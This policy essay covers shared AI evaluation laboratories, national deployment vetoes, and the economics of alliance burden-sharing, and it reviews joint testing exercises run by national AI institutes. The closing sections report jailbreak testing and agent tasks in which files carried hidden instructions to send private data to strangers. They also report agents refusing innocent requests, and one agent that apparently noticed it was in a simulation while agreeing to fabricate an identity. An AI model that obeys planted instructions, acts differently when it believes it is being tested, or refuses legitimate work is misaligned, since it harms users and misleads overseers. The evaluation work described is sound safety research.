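# Jointly owned AI evaluation facilities and national vetoes over deployment

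## Shared AI testing and the right to refuse deployment

Several governments now test the most capable AI models, often before public release, and most do so through their own institutes. With a jointly owned AI evaluation facility, a group of states would instead pay for one laboratory, hold shares in it and use its findings, while each kept some right to refuse a model the laboratory had examined.

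Suppose five states fund such a laboratory. A developer submits a new model, and the staff spend three weeks trying to get it to break into the kind of software that runs pumps and valves. It succeeds fairly often, though mostly when an expert steers it. After seeing the results, four governments would allow the release and watch for trouble. The fifth, whose water supply runs on this software, refuses. What happens next depends on what the five agreed to share, which may be much less than joint ownership of the laboratory suggests.

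### Four decisions inside "shared governance"

The example contains four decisions: what to test, what the results mean, who sees them, and whether the model may be deployed. States can share any one of these decisions and make the others nationally, so "shared governance" means very little unless it is clear which decisions are shared.

AI evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do, how it fails and what harm it could cause. Some of it is routine, such as putting a fixed set of questions to the model and counting the right answers. In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make the model misbehave, as the staff did with the pumps. Both depend on evaluation infrastructure, meaning the computers, model access, tests, software, staff and funding needed to run an evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates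 authority over infrastructure from authority over design (which harms count, which tasks to set, how to score them), since an evaluator can have one without the other. The paper examines twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Where Africans led the design but outsiders controlled the infrastructure, the evaluators reached partial independence at best. The paper concedes that twelve cases can show only a pattern, and its definition of independence already includes the ability to run and repeat tests. The finding is still relevant to the five owners, because a vote on the test plan is worth less to a state that could not repeat the test. Kenya was in roughly that position in a 2025 joint exercise, when it wrote tasks on fraud and phishing that a lead institute then ran.

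Governments also have to interpret the results. A test might find that the model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, but running more attempts would not show how much success is too much. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, went line by line through a blueprint for US federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. The blueprint's provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rest on the term "severe risk", which it never defines. The field also has no agreed ways to measure loss of control over a model, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. So the five governments could accept every measurement the laboratory made and still disagree about whether the need for an expert's help is reassuring.

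Partners also have to decide who sees which test results, because a full account of how a model broke into industrial software is, in part, a set of instructions for doing it. In February 2026 the network of national AI institutes announced agreement on principles such as reproducibility and transparency, but it still listed what information to share as an open question, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). National practice can be more closed. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

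Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to firms or to a state's own agencies. Even within one country, the body that tests a model need not be the one that decides on its release. Khan points out that under OpenAI's blueprint, a US government body would have to evaluate each frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Five states that jointly own a testing facility face the same choice. If they share only the testing, any one of them can refuse deployment as an ordinary national decision. If they also grant permission jointly, one state's refusal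 may block deployment in all five, or the other four may outvote it.

### Kinds of refusal

Under a general veto, one owner's refusal stops deployment or use for every owner. The fifth state can therefore keep the model out of all five countries, but not out of a sixth that never joined. In a rough parallel outside any shared facility, one government made a decision that applied to citizens of all other countries. Earlier in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

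An own-territory veto binds only in the refusing state's territory or for its own forces. If one of five partner states refuses a model, it bars the model from its market and ministries while the other four go ahead. Partners will find this much easier to accept than a general veto, but it doesn't stop harm from crossing borders. Someone in one of the other four countries could still use the model to attack the refusing state's water system over the internet. An own-territory veto therefore gives a government most of what it wants if its concern is bad medical advice to its own citizens and it can enforce the veto. It offers little protection against cyberattacks, so a government worried about those has a reason to hold out for a general veto, which its partners will be reluctant to grant. Much of the difficulty in designing a shared facility comes from this difference.

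A caveat is a standing limit that a state sets on the use of its contribution to a shared asset. One owner might lend the laboratory its computers on condition that nobody uses them to test offensive hacking skills. The limit applies to every model and the partners know of it beforehand, so they can plan around it, though doing so has drawbacks.

Withholding means refusing to supply something the shared asset needs, such as crews, data or access to a model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, until US authorities had tested them. Anthropic did not provide its Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites a Politico report. By 11 October Washington had reportedly dropped the request,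 according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute kept its staff, budget and legal freedom to test but lacked the model, even though nobody had vetoed a British decision.

### Why states would pool

Skilled testers are scarce. The UK institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* credits those hires with helping to build the trust behind the institute's access agreements with developers. Five small institutes would compete with one another, and with the companies, for the same few people. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that testing for national-security risks needs expertise found only in institutions like those the US and Britain have set up, and in the government agencies they work with. Microsoft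 has agreements with both institutions, so it has some interest in the claim, but a state without such an institute would find it hard to refute.

Computing cost is a weaker argument for sharing a facility than it first looks, at least for modest tests. Among the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, the SAfriSenti team ran its benchmark on university hardware and some rented cloud time, with no external funding. Sustained funding seems harder to secure. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, relied on computing credits from five short-term sources, and none of the twelve projects had a standing arrangement with dedicated computers, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Frontier models change every few months, so a government that can afford one evaluation may have nothing left for the next. A common budget would help most with funding these repeated evaluations.

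Access to models is a strong reason for middle-sized states to pool their testing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that they cannot match the United States or China across the whole chain of AI technology and should not attempt self-sufficiency, but do need some capacity of their own. Britain's institute is, according to Business Standard, the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but money did not protect it from the American request. In October, however, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that testing of the latest models was under way, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Five states with five markets might be harder to brush aside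 than one, but a larger foreign customer may not have changed the answer, because the request came from the developers' own government.

Secrecy also favours a single site. Under agreements of May 2026 between the US testing body and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Every extra site that holds such a model is another place it could be stolen from. But staff from five states would need clearance to work at a single site. Khan judges that even inside the US government the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for this work do not exist in usable form, and that this problem may be far larger than that of gathering the intelligence.

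### Why they would keep a veto

Voters will blame their own government if a model does harm at home, whoever tested it. A policy paper that the UK government published in 2023, an early statement on shared testing, called for tests before and after deployment, and added that these did not affect the duty of governments to protect their citizens wherever the models are deployed.

Security is a second motive for refusal, and it is awkward for partners because the refusing state may not be free to explain its decision to them. For example, its intelligence services may have told it that a hostile group is waiting for exactly this capability. In the September episode, a US official said Washington wanted to make American systems secure before allies received the models. Mint also quoted the official as saying, "Because they're American companies". The two explanations are hard to separate, and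 a joint facility would face the same ambiguity. A state with its own developer gains when it refuses a foreign rival's model and loses when it refuses the home product, and it can present either choice as a safety decision.

Law limits how much control over deployment governments could give up. The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class tied to training computation (above 10^25 operations). An EU member among the five owners would have to apply the Act regardless of how the other four judged the test results. A state that keeps its veto and still receives the results may also be tempted to free-ride by paying less than its share.

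### Whether such a facility exists

As of early December 2026, states do not appear to jointly own any facility for testing frontier models. Joint ownership would require states to hold shares in the facility, fund it from a common budget, and give it computers and staff that belong to the facility rather than to one member. National institutes that coordinate do not meet this definition because each keeps its own staff, money and computers and agrees with the others on methods or on a particular exercise.

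The main coordinating body of this kind is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Bilateral deals are similar. According to the text reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October commits them to regular exchanges on evaluation methods, and they are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

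The declarations of autumn 2026 were more ambitious but did not extend joint ownership. On 21 September leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission backed a text that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory testing before deployment and for "trusted evaluation" that countries in every region could use, and they asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* explained that the text creates neither a new agency nor a global testing regime, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) called it "just a call to action". On 9 November nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) together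 with nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the United States nor China signed it. The signatories promise a common evaluation framework and a public repository of non-sensitive findings, while oversight stays with national authorities. In terms of the four decisions, they have begun to share the methods and some of the results, but have not changed who permits deployment.

China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. In July, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) describes the organisation's aims as cooperation and global governance and does not mention a laboratory.

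The closest thing to shared testing capacity is a consortium that the European Commission's AI Office has set up under contract to build cyber tests for advanced models and to assess models on request. It consists of two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and the French national testing laboratory LNE, according to IT Pro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. Member states may well benefit, but the customer is an EU body and no state holds a share. Two related cases are less clear: the AI test sites that the EU co-funds and NATO's test centres, where states may share some costs. Neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration treats them as common sites for testing frontier models.

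Meanwhile, governments are still building their own facilities. The Dutch prime minister backed a national AI safety institute in September, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026). On 1 December, EU ministers were still calling for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Taylor and Tan's *AI Multilateralism* advocates co-ownership. Under its plan, which remains a proposal, a small coalition of middle powers would build and govern shared AI infrastructure, including evaluation, over 36 months.

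Evidence about how owners would behave therefore has to come from other fields. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, used the International Atomic Energy Agency as a comparison. That agency inspects and sets standards, which fits the institution Støre had in mind better than it fits a laboratory with five owners. Defence and monitoring offer a richer record on ownership, cost shares and refusals, because states have for decades bought aircraft together, flown them under national limits and blocked one another's exports. The analogy is loose in one respect that matters throughout, because a partner can ground an aircraft by refusing to let its crews fly, but a model already on sale in four countries is hard to keep out of the fifth.

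## How free-riding and vetoes act on a shared facility

Suppose the testing laboratory has ten owners, a thorough test of a new model costs 10 units, and the findings are worth 3 units to each owner. No owner will pay for the test alone, since it would lose 7. If each pays 1, each comes out 2 ahead. But an owner does better still if the other nine pay and it doesn't. The nine would then pay about 1.11 each and still gain from running the test. Even if six owners dropped out, the remaining four would pay 2.50 each and still gain. Every finance ministry can therefore conclude that the test will go ahead without its money.

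### Why large members pay more than their share

Free-riding also occurs in military alliances. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) examines why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than its smaller NATO allies did. It treats the alliance's defence as a collective good, meaning that nobody can practically exclude those who don't pay, or that one more member can benefit at little or no extra cost, or both. Test findings are similarly cheap to share, because another copy of a report costs almost nothing. Excluding non-payers is easier than in defence, since the laboratory can withhold the report from them. But if the developer repairs the model after a bad result, everyone who uses it benefits, including those who didn't pay.

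In Olson and Zeckhauser's argument, a state decides how much to spend on defence and how much on everything else. When its allies spend more, the state gets some protection free. This acts like a rise in income, and the state uses part of the gain to cut its own defence budget and buy other things. Each ally adjusts to the others until none wants to change. Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two invented countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for a unit of defence. Alone, each would buy some. When they are allies, Big Atlantis buys as much as it would have alone, which is more than Little Atlantis would ever buy, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. In practice, a country that has already given up a lot for defence grows reluctant to give up more. Allowing for that, Little Atlantis pays something, but still less than in proportion to its size.

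The same thing happens in the laboratory if one owner is much larger than the rest. Suppose the large owner values a test at 12 and the nine small owners value it at 2 each, so the total is still 30. The large owner buys the test for 10 and the others pay nothing. A second test is worth 8 to the large owner and 1.5 to each small one. Its total value is 21.5, more than twice its cost, but nobody buys it because each owner weighs the full price against its own gain alone. The group therefore tests too little, as well as sharing the bill unevenly.

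The large owner might threaten to stop paying unless the others contribute. Olson and Zeckhauser doubt that this works. The large member loses the most if it carries out the threat and gains little if the threat succeeds, because a small member adds little even when it gives in.

Changing the way members pay works better. If each member pays an agreed percentage of every extra unit, the second test costs each of the ten owners 1. The small owners gain 1.5 each from it and the large owner gains 8, so all ten have reason to vote for it. Thomas Schelling had suggested a similar rule for alliances, fixing each country's share and leaving the total open, so that when a country pays its tenth of the bill, the others pay the remaining nine tenths. National institutes that only cooperate have no such arrangement, and this may be the best economic argument for owning a laboratory jointly. The shares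 don't have to be equal, but they should roughly follow what each owner gains.

Members may not pay what a formula assigns them. The United Nations also assesses its members by formula, and Olson and Zeckhauser found that, in a sample of 97 members in 1961, the larger ones were better at paying what they owed.

### The evidence from NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 1964 data for fourteen NATO members. The United States spent 9.0% of its output on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between economic size and defence burden was 0.49, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Portugal, the most obvious exception, had the second-smallest economy and the second-heaviest burden, probably because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which was no concern of the alliance.

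Their more useful result for a laboratory concerns NATO's common supply depots and pipelines, which the allies paid for by negotiated percentages. By the paper's figures for 1960, the United States had about 63% of the members' combined national income and about 74% of their combined military budgets, but paid only 37% of the infrastructure bill. Norway, with roughly half a per cent of the income, paid 2.2%. Relative to income, infrastructure spending, unlike military spending, fell more heavily on small members. Percentage shares don't fully explain this, because the depots stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, which gave smaller allies another reason to pay. A government that hosts an AI laboratory would have a similar reason.

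Todd Sandler and several co-authors later questioned whether an alliance produces a single good. In their joint-product account, defence spending yields some benefits for every ally and others only for the country that pays. A nuclear deterrent that scares off an attacker protects every ally. Forces that limit damage on a country's own soil mostly protect that country, so allies of every size have to buy their own. On this view, free-riding should have weakened after 1967, when NATO moved to a strategy that relied more on conventional forces. Sandler and Hartley (2001) review the research in *Economics of alliances* and connect how allies share burdens to strategy, weapons technology, perceived threats and membership.

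Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, doubt that the type of weapon alone determines how much allies free-ride, and think the closeness of the allies' interests matters more. Protective weapons may make the allies' shared promise more credible, because a well-protected country risks less by coming to an ally's aid.

Plümper and Neumayer also have a serious objection to the original test. Large countries have wider interests, and the United States would spend more on defence than Denmark even if neither belonged to an alliance, so a correlation between size and burden can't show that Denmark is free-riding. They instead studied growth in spending from 1956 to 1988, and estimated how strongly each smaller ally responded when American spending grew, and when Soviet spending grew faster than American. They counted an ally as a free-rider if the two responses added up to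 less than one. Most of the smaller allies were free-riders, but the smallest were no worse than the middle-sized, which contradicts the half of the theory that says free-riding increases as countries get smaller. With Portugal set aside as an outlier, countries close to the Warsaw Pact free-rode less, and free-riding increased with the distance between an ally's capital and Moscow.

More recent work also puts less weight on size. Josh Alley, a research associate at the University of Virginia's Statecraft Lab, concluded that free-riding according to economic weight is unusual in alliances, perhaps because security is only partly a public good or because allies bargain with one another (Statecraft Lab 2021). *Contributing to the global public good* (Krüger and Neugart 2026) treats Russia's annexation of Crimea as a natural experiment and compares each NATO member with a synthetic control,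 a statistical stand-in assembled from other countries. Members that share a land border with Russia or Ukraine raised their spending more than their stand-ins did, while the other members did not cut theirs. That is a little better than simple free-riding would predict, though the annexation presumably alarmed the distant allies too.

All this evidence is about how allies behave inside NATO. It is harder to establish whether membership itself makes a state spend less, and TSPMI, the politics institute of Vilnius University, notes that researchers in the field have not applied robust causal methods to that question.

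For the laboratory, a government's size is therefore a weaker guide to what it will pay than its exposure to the risks. A government that worries about its water system will probably pay more willingly than a richer one that doesn't. Owners will also pay more readily for things they can use at home, such as trained staff or tests in their own language. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded from this kind of private benefit that allies who distrust one another may contribute more. A laboratory could raise money by offering such benefits, but national projects might then crowd out the common test.

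### One good test, one careless owner

So far every contribution has counted equally towards a total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that free-riding changes when contributions combine differently. Everyone gets the level that the largest contributor provides if the good is best-shot, or the level that the smallest provides if it is weakest-link.

Testing is close to a best-shot good, because once one laboratory has shown that a model can break into pump software, a weaker test in another country adds little. Hirshleifer found that groups underprovide such goods even more than ordinary collective goods, since each member has reason to wait for someone else's good attempt. Security is close to a weakest-link good. If nine owners guard their copies of a model well and the tenth doesn't, a thief will go to the tenth. Hirshleifer found much less underprovision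 of these goods, because a member that slackens also lowers its own level of security and can't count on others to make up the difference. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports games in which the players moved one after another, and the results strongly confirmed the theory.

The encouraging result about weakest links depends on members having similar stakes. A state with no AI developer and little critical software online may lose almost nothing from a leak, and so will spend little on preventing one. Money spent helping the worst owner then reduces the overall risk more than money spent improving the best. Suppose nine sites each have a 2% chance of leaking a model in a given year and a tenth has a 20% chance, so the chance of at least one leak is about 33%. Halving the risk at each of the nine careful sites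 lowers this to 27%, while bringing the tenth down to 2% lowers it to 18%.

A single site would remove most of these links, but not all, because an owner that receives the full technical report can leak it. It would also pay for the one good test that nobody would buy alone.

### Adding vetoes

If each of the ten owners has a general veto and independently approves a tested model with probability 0.9, all ten approve only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At least eight approve 93% of the time.

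Suppose also that a test pays off only if the model is released, because the owners wanted the findings so they could use the model with confidence. At a 0.35 chance of release, the test is worth 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 to each owner, barely above the share of 1 that each pays. If each owner's chance of approving drops to 0.85, the test is worth 0.59 to each, less than each pays. Owners break even when that chance is just under 0.9.

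| Chance that each owner approves | All ten approve | At least eight approve | Value of a test if all ten must approve | Value if eight must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 99% | 1.80 | 2.97 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 93% | 1.05 | 2.79 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 82% | 0.59 | 2.46 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 68% | 0.32 | 2.03 |

The last column flatters the eight-vote rule, because it ignores what a release costs the owners who voted against it.

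One reluctant owner can do this damage alone. If nine owners approve 95% of the time and the tenth only half the time, all ten approve in about 32% of cases, and the test is worth 0.95 to each of the nine, so they would do better to leave.

This calculation omits the value of the test to the state that blocks the model, which may be greater than its value to anyone else. A state that refuses a model because of the risk to its pumps has learned which pumps to repair. It needs that warning even if its veto holds, because a developer outside the group may release a similar model within months, and the blocked model may itself be on sale in a country that never joined.

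At an approval rate of 0.85, paying makes sense again if a little over 0.5 of the test's value of 3, or about a sixth, survives a refusal. I expect warnings to be worth at least that much for cyber tests, and perhaps less for a test of whether a model gives sound medical advice, which is of little use to a country that has no access to the model. A warning is also useful only to owners who see enough detail to act on it. A laboratory that sent its owners only a pass or a fail would come close to the pessimistic assumption.

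A veto that applies only to an owner's own territory avoids most of the problem. If one owner refuses, the other nine still benefit from release, and the refusing state still has the warning from the test. Owners can also make a test less valuable before anyone votes by restricting how their contributions can be used, as governments did with their troops in Afghanistan.

### Ten vetoes and one test

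The calculation also assumed that the ten governments would decide independently, but they would not, because they would all read the same report. If they simply followed it, they would all approve or all refuse, and if reports were favourable 90% of the time, 90% of models would be released instead of 35%. The example therefore overstates both the deadlock and the protection that the vetoes provide.

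Suppose ten governments each run a separate test on a dangerous model, and each test misses the danger one time in five, for unrelated reasons. All ten would miss it about once in ten million cases. Now suppose they rely instead on one better joint test that misses the danger only one time in ten. When it does, the report gives no government a reason to use its veto, and all ten approve the model. The chance of a mistaken release is therefore at least 10%, however many governments hold vetoes. A second test that also missed one time in ten, but independently of the first, would cut that minimum to 1%.

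Real tests would not fail so independently, because two laboratories may use the same published methods and get the same limited access from the developer, and so overlook the same ability. A badly designed test can also make a harmless model look dangerous and produce ten refusals at once.

The ten vetoes are a useful check on judgement, because owners can accept the same measurement and still disagree about the release. However, they do not protect against a faulty measurement.

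Governments can also free-ride on each other's reading of the evaluation report. When any one owner can stop a release, one careful reader is enough, so careful reading becomes a best-shot good and each government can leave it to the others. By the same logic, a second test looks wasteful, although it would do more than anything else to make the vetoes informative. Owners who set up a joint laboratory to avoid duplication will find it hard to fund a repeat of its tests.

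### How many owners should have to agree

If unanimity is so costly, the ten owners could let any eight of them decide. The standard way to think about that choice comes from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask how many members of a group a person would want to require to agree before the group acts. External costs are those a member suffers when others decide against its interests. They fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody consents to being harmed. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more members have to agree, and rise steeply near unanimity. The best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

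Decision costs rise steeply because of hold-outs. When everyone must agree, each member can try to sell its consent for the whole gain from the agreement, since nobody else can supply that consent. Under a rule of eight out of ten, the others can turn to someone else. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where a fifth of the neighbouring property owners can block a change in zoning. A stubborn owner who is offered compensation there will hesitate to refuse it, since the protest may fail for lack of other objectors. A general veto can therefore lower the laboratory's approval rate below 0.9, because an owner may refuse a model it has no real objection to in the hope of a trade concession.

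In the ten-owner example, if each owner approves 90% of releases, decisions are again independent, and eight votes are enough for release, an owner will be outvoted in about 8% of cases. Suppose it gains nothing from those releases and also suffers a loss from each one. It still does better under the eight-vote rule than under unanimity unless each loss exceeds about 19.5, or six and a half times the value of a test. The loss is far smaller than that for a government that merely dislikes a model, but it could be far larger for one whose water supply might fail.

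The owners can keep unanimity and still release the model by paying the objector. Buchanan and Tullock's *The Rule of Unanimity* gives the example of residents who suffer from a factory's smoke and pay towards the equipment that would stop it, so that everyone can agree. Nine owners who each gain 3 from a release could together offer the tenth up to 27 to repair its pumps first. If the repairs cost 5, a deal is possible. But the tenth owner has an incentive to claim that the repairs cost 25, and the bargaining may still be going on when the developer replaces the model, probably within the year.

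The main objection to majority rule is that some states would not join under it. Buchanan and Tullock's own theory supports this objection. They argue that when a collective decision could do a member very severe harm, that member's external costs stay high under every rule short of near-unanimity, so it may rationally prefer to stay outside and bear the costs of acting alone. A government that expects to be outvoted on the safety of its water system is in this position. Without a veto, the laboratory might have six owners instead of ten, and each would pay 1.67 for a test instead of 1. The six would still gain if they could decide among themselves, so the laboratory could still be worthwhile with fewer members. Losing a member matters more if that state is the one that has the models.

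States also find it harder to agree on a rule than Buchanan and Tullock's individuals do. Those individuals choose the rule without knowing which side they will be on in future votes, so each can weigh the chance of winning against the chance of losing. A government with a large AI developer at home already knows that it will usually want releases, and a government without one may know that it will usually be worried about them. Buchanan and Tullock note that members of divided groups have the most to fear from being outvoted and so insist on near-unanimity, but that these groups also need the most bargaining to reach it.

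Members of a joint body may not do what they formally agreed to do. At The Hague in 2025, NATO's members pledged by consensus to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP. Müllner (2026), in *Beyond “5% of GDP”*, found strong support concentrated among the allies on the eastern flank and in Britain, while others accepted, reinterpreted, postponed or resisted the commitment. The owners of a shared evaluation facility could likewise approve a test budget unanimously and then pay it late.

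A unanimity rule favors whatever outcome applies when the owners don't all agree. One of ten owners can keep a new model off the market if release requires all ten approvals, or keep an existing model on sale if withdrawal requires all ten votes.

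## Joint testing by national AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science organised a series of exercises in which national institutes tested the same models and compared results. These exercises are the closest states have come to running a shared laboratory. The network's ten members are the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union's AI Office.

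### A network without a budget or a vote

The Network began with a statement of intent that governments released at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany signed it and were potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but in September the US secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would take the last place instead. The institutes launched the Network in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States was its first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

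A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety institutes" from the network's name, and Britain became coordinator. The British government announced both changes on 9 December 2025 in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* and presented them as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Members also have national aims. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the institute takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

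The Network's press release, its later guidance and its exercise reports mention no common budget, no common staff, no voting rule and no power over deployment. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* reports that the Network announced more than $11 million at its launch for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, but this was the total of separate pledges, not a fund the Network could spend. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over model providers, but they come from EU law, not from its membership in the Network.

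Without a vote, members publish what they agree on and list the rest as open questions, as they did in February 2026. This works for guidance, where disputed points can wait, but it would not work for a release decision, because the model is either on sale or not while the owners are undecided.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can mark. It advises them to define what they want to measure before choosing a test, avoid tests on which all the best models already score highly, and check automated marking against human judgement on a sample. It does not cover red-teaming, tests of AI agents or studies of how much a model helps a person do something. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so the five governments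 with the vulnerable water system could follow it fully and still disagree about a release. The members intend to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, to see whether they would get the same scores. They used public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, and knew that two of these were probably too easy to distinguish between good models.

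When national AI institutes tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first scored it at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The three teams then shared their code and read one another's logs, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They traced the gap to how their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on how much text the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

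On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 in Britain's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. The gap came from the teams' instructions rather than any mistake. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams had used basic ones.

Debugging can close a gap like the one in mathematics, but the gap in reading comes from a choice about how hard testers should try to get good results from a model. Joint owners would have to make that choice together, and it depends on their concerns. A government worried about attackers needs to know the best result a skilled user could get, whereas one buying a model for its tax office may care more about ordinary use. The July 2026 guidance recommends that evaluators always mark answers the same way, but allows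 them to adapt the instructions to each model when they want to find out what it can do.

The pilot also shows a drawback of testing at a single site. The teams found the marking problem because they had three results to compare. One laboratory using Singapore's original set-up would have reported 89.9%, and its owners would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

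In the exercise published in February 2025, Singapore and Japan led tests in ten languages, and Britain led a strand on cybersecurity. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran them all on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules).

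Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. But on privacy, the better model scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best other language.

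A third model marked every answer so that the institutes could see whether a machine might replace the human reviewers. Its marks differed from the reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, and on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the automated judge accepted the answer because of the warning. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The answer explained what the test needs and advised getting legal advice. The automated judge passed it, but the human reviewer thought that the detail encouraged the act.

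Human reviewers also had difficulties. Canada's institute translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, but judged the answers by the law and culture that Hong Kong immigrants meet in Canada. One prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as copyrighted, but its copyright in Canada ended in 2016, so the request was harmless there. Owners of a joint laboratory would often face this problem, since the same answer can be an offence in one member state and lawful in another. The laboratory could record what the model did, but each owner would have to apply its own law.

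In the cybersecurity strand, Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on a private benchmark written by the French institute. The French test had 13,000 prompts, and Britain ran each one ten times. By letting another government run its private test, France showed on a small scale the trust that a shared laboratory would need every day. The institutes also agreed on instructions and software beforehand, which saved them much of the reconciling they had done in the pilot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The paper warns against treating the results as a sign that any model is unsafe or fit for release.

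### Agents in nine languages

The most recent published exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Nine members took part, not including the United States. Singapore again led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. Others made an innocent request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group made innocent requests that were easy to get wrong, for example because several contacts shared a name.

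The larger of the two agents passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In the earlier exercise, which tested conversation rather than actions, the best categories had reached about 99%. The results are only loosely comparable because the models and topics had changed. The pass rates also mix danger with incompetence, because an agent failed if it refused an innocent request or, on some innocent tasks, couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A government that read only the pass rates would think the agents more dangerous than the test had shown, though perhaps less dangerous than a more competent agent would be.

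The small samples and artificial tools also make the results less certain. Each model had only one run per language, so a different result on three tasks would change a pass rate by about two points. Agents occasionally appeared to notice that they were in a simulation. One agreed to invent a false identity for a social security application and remarked that people should use such simulations responsibly.

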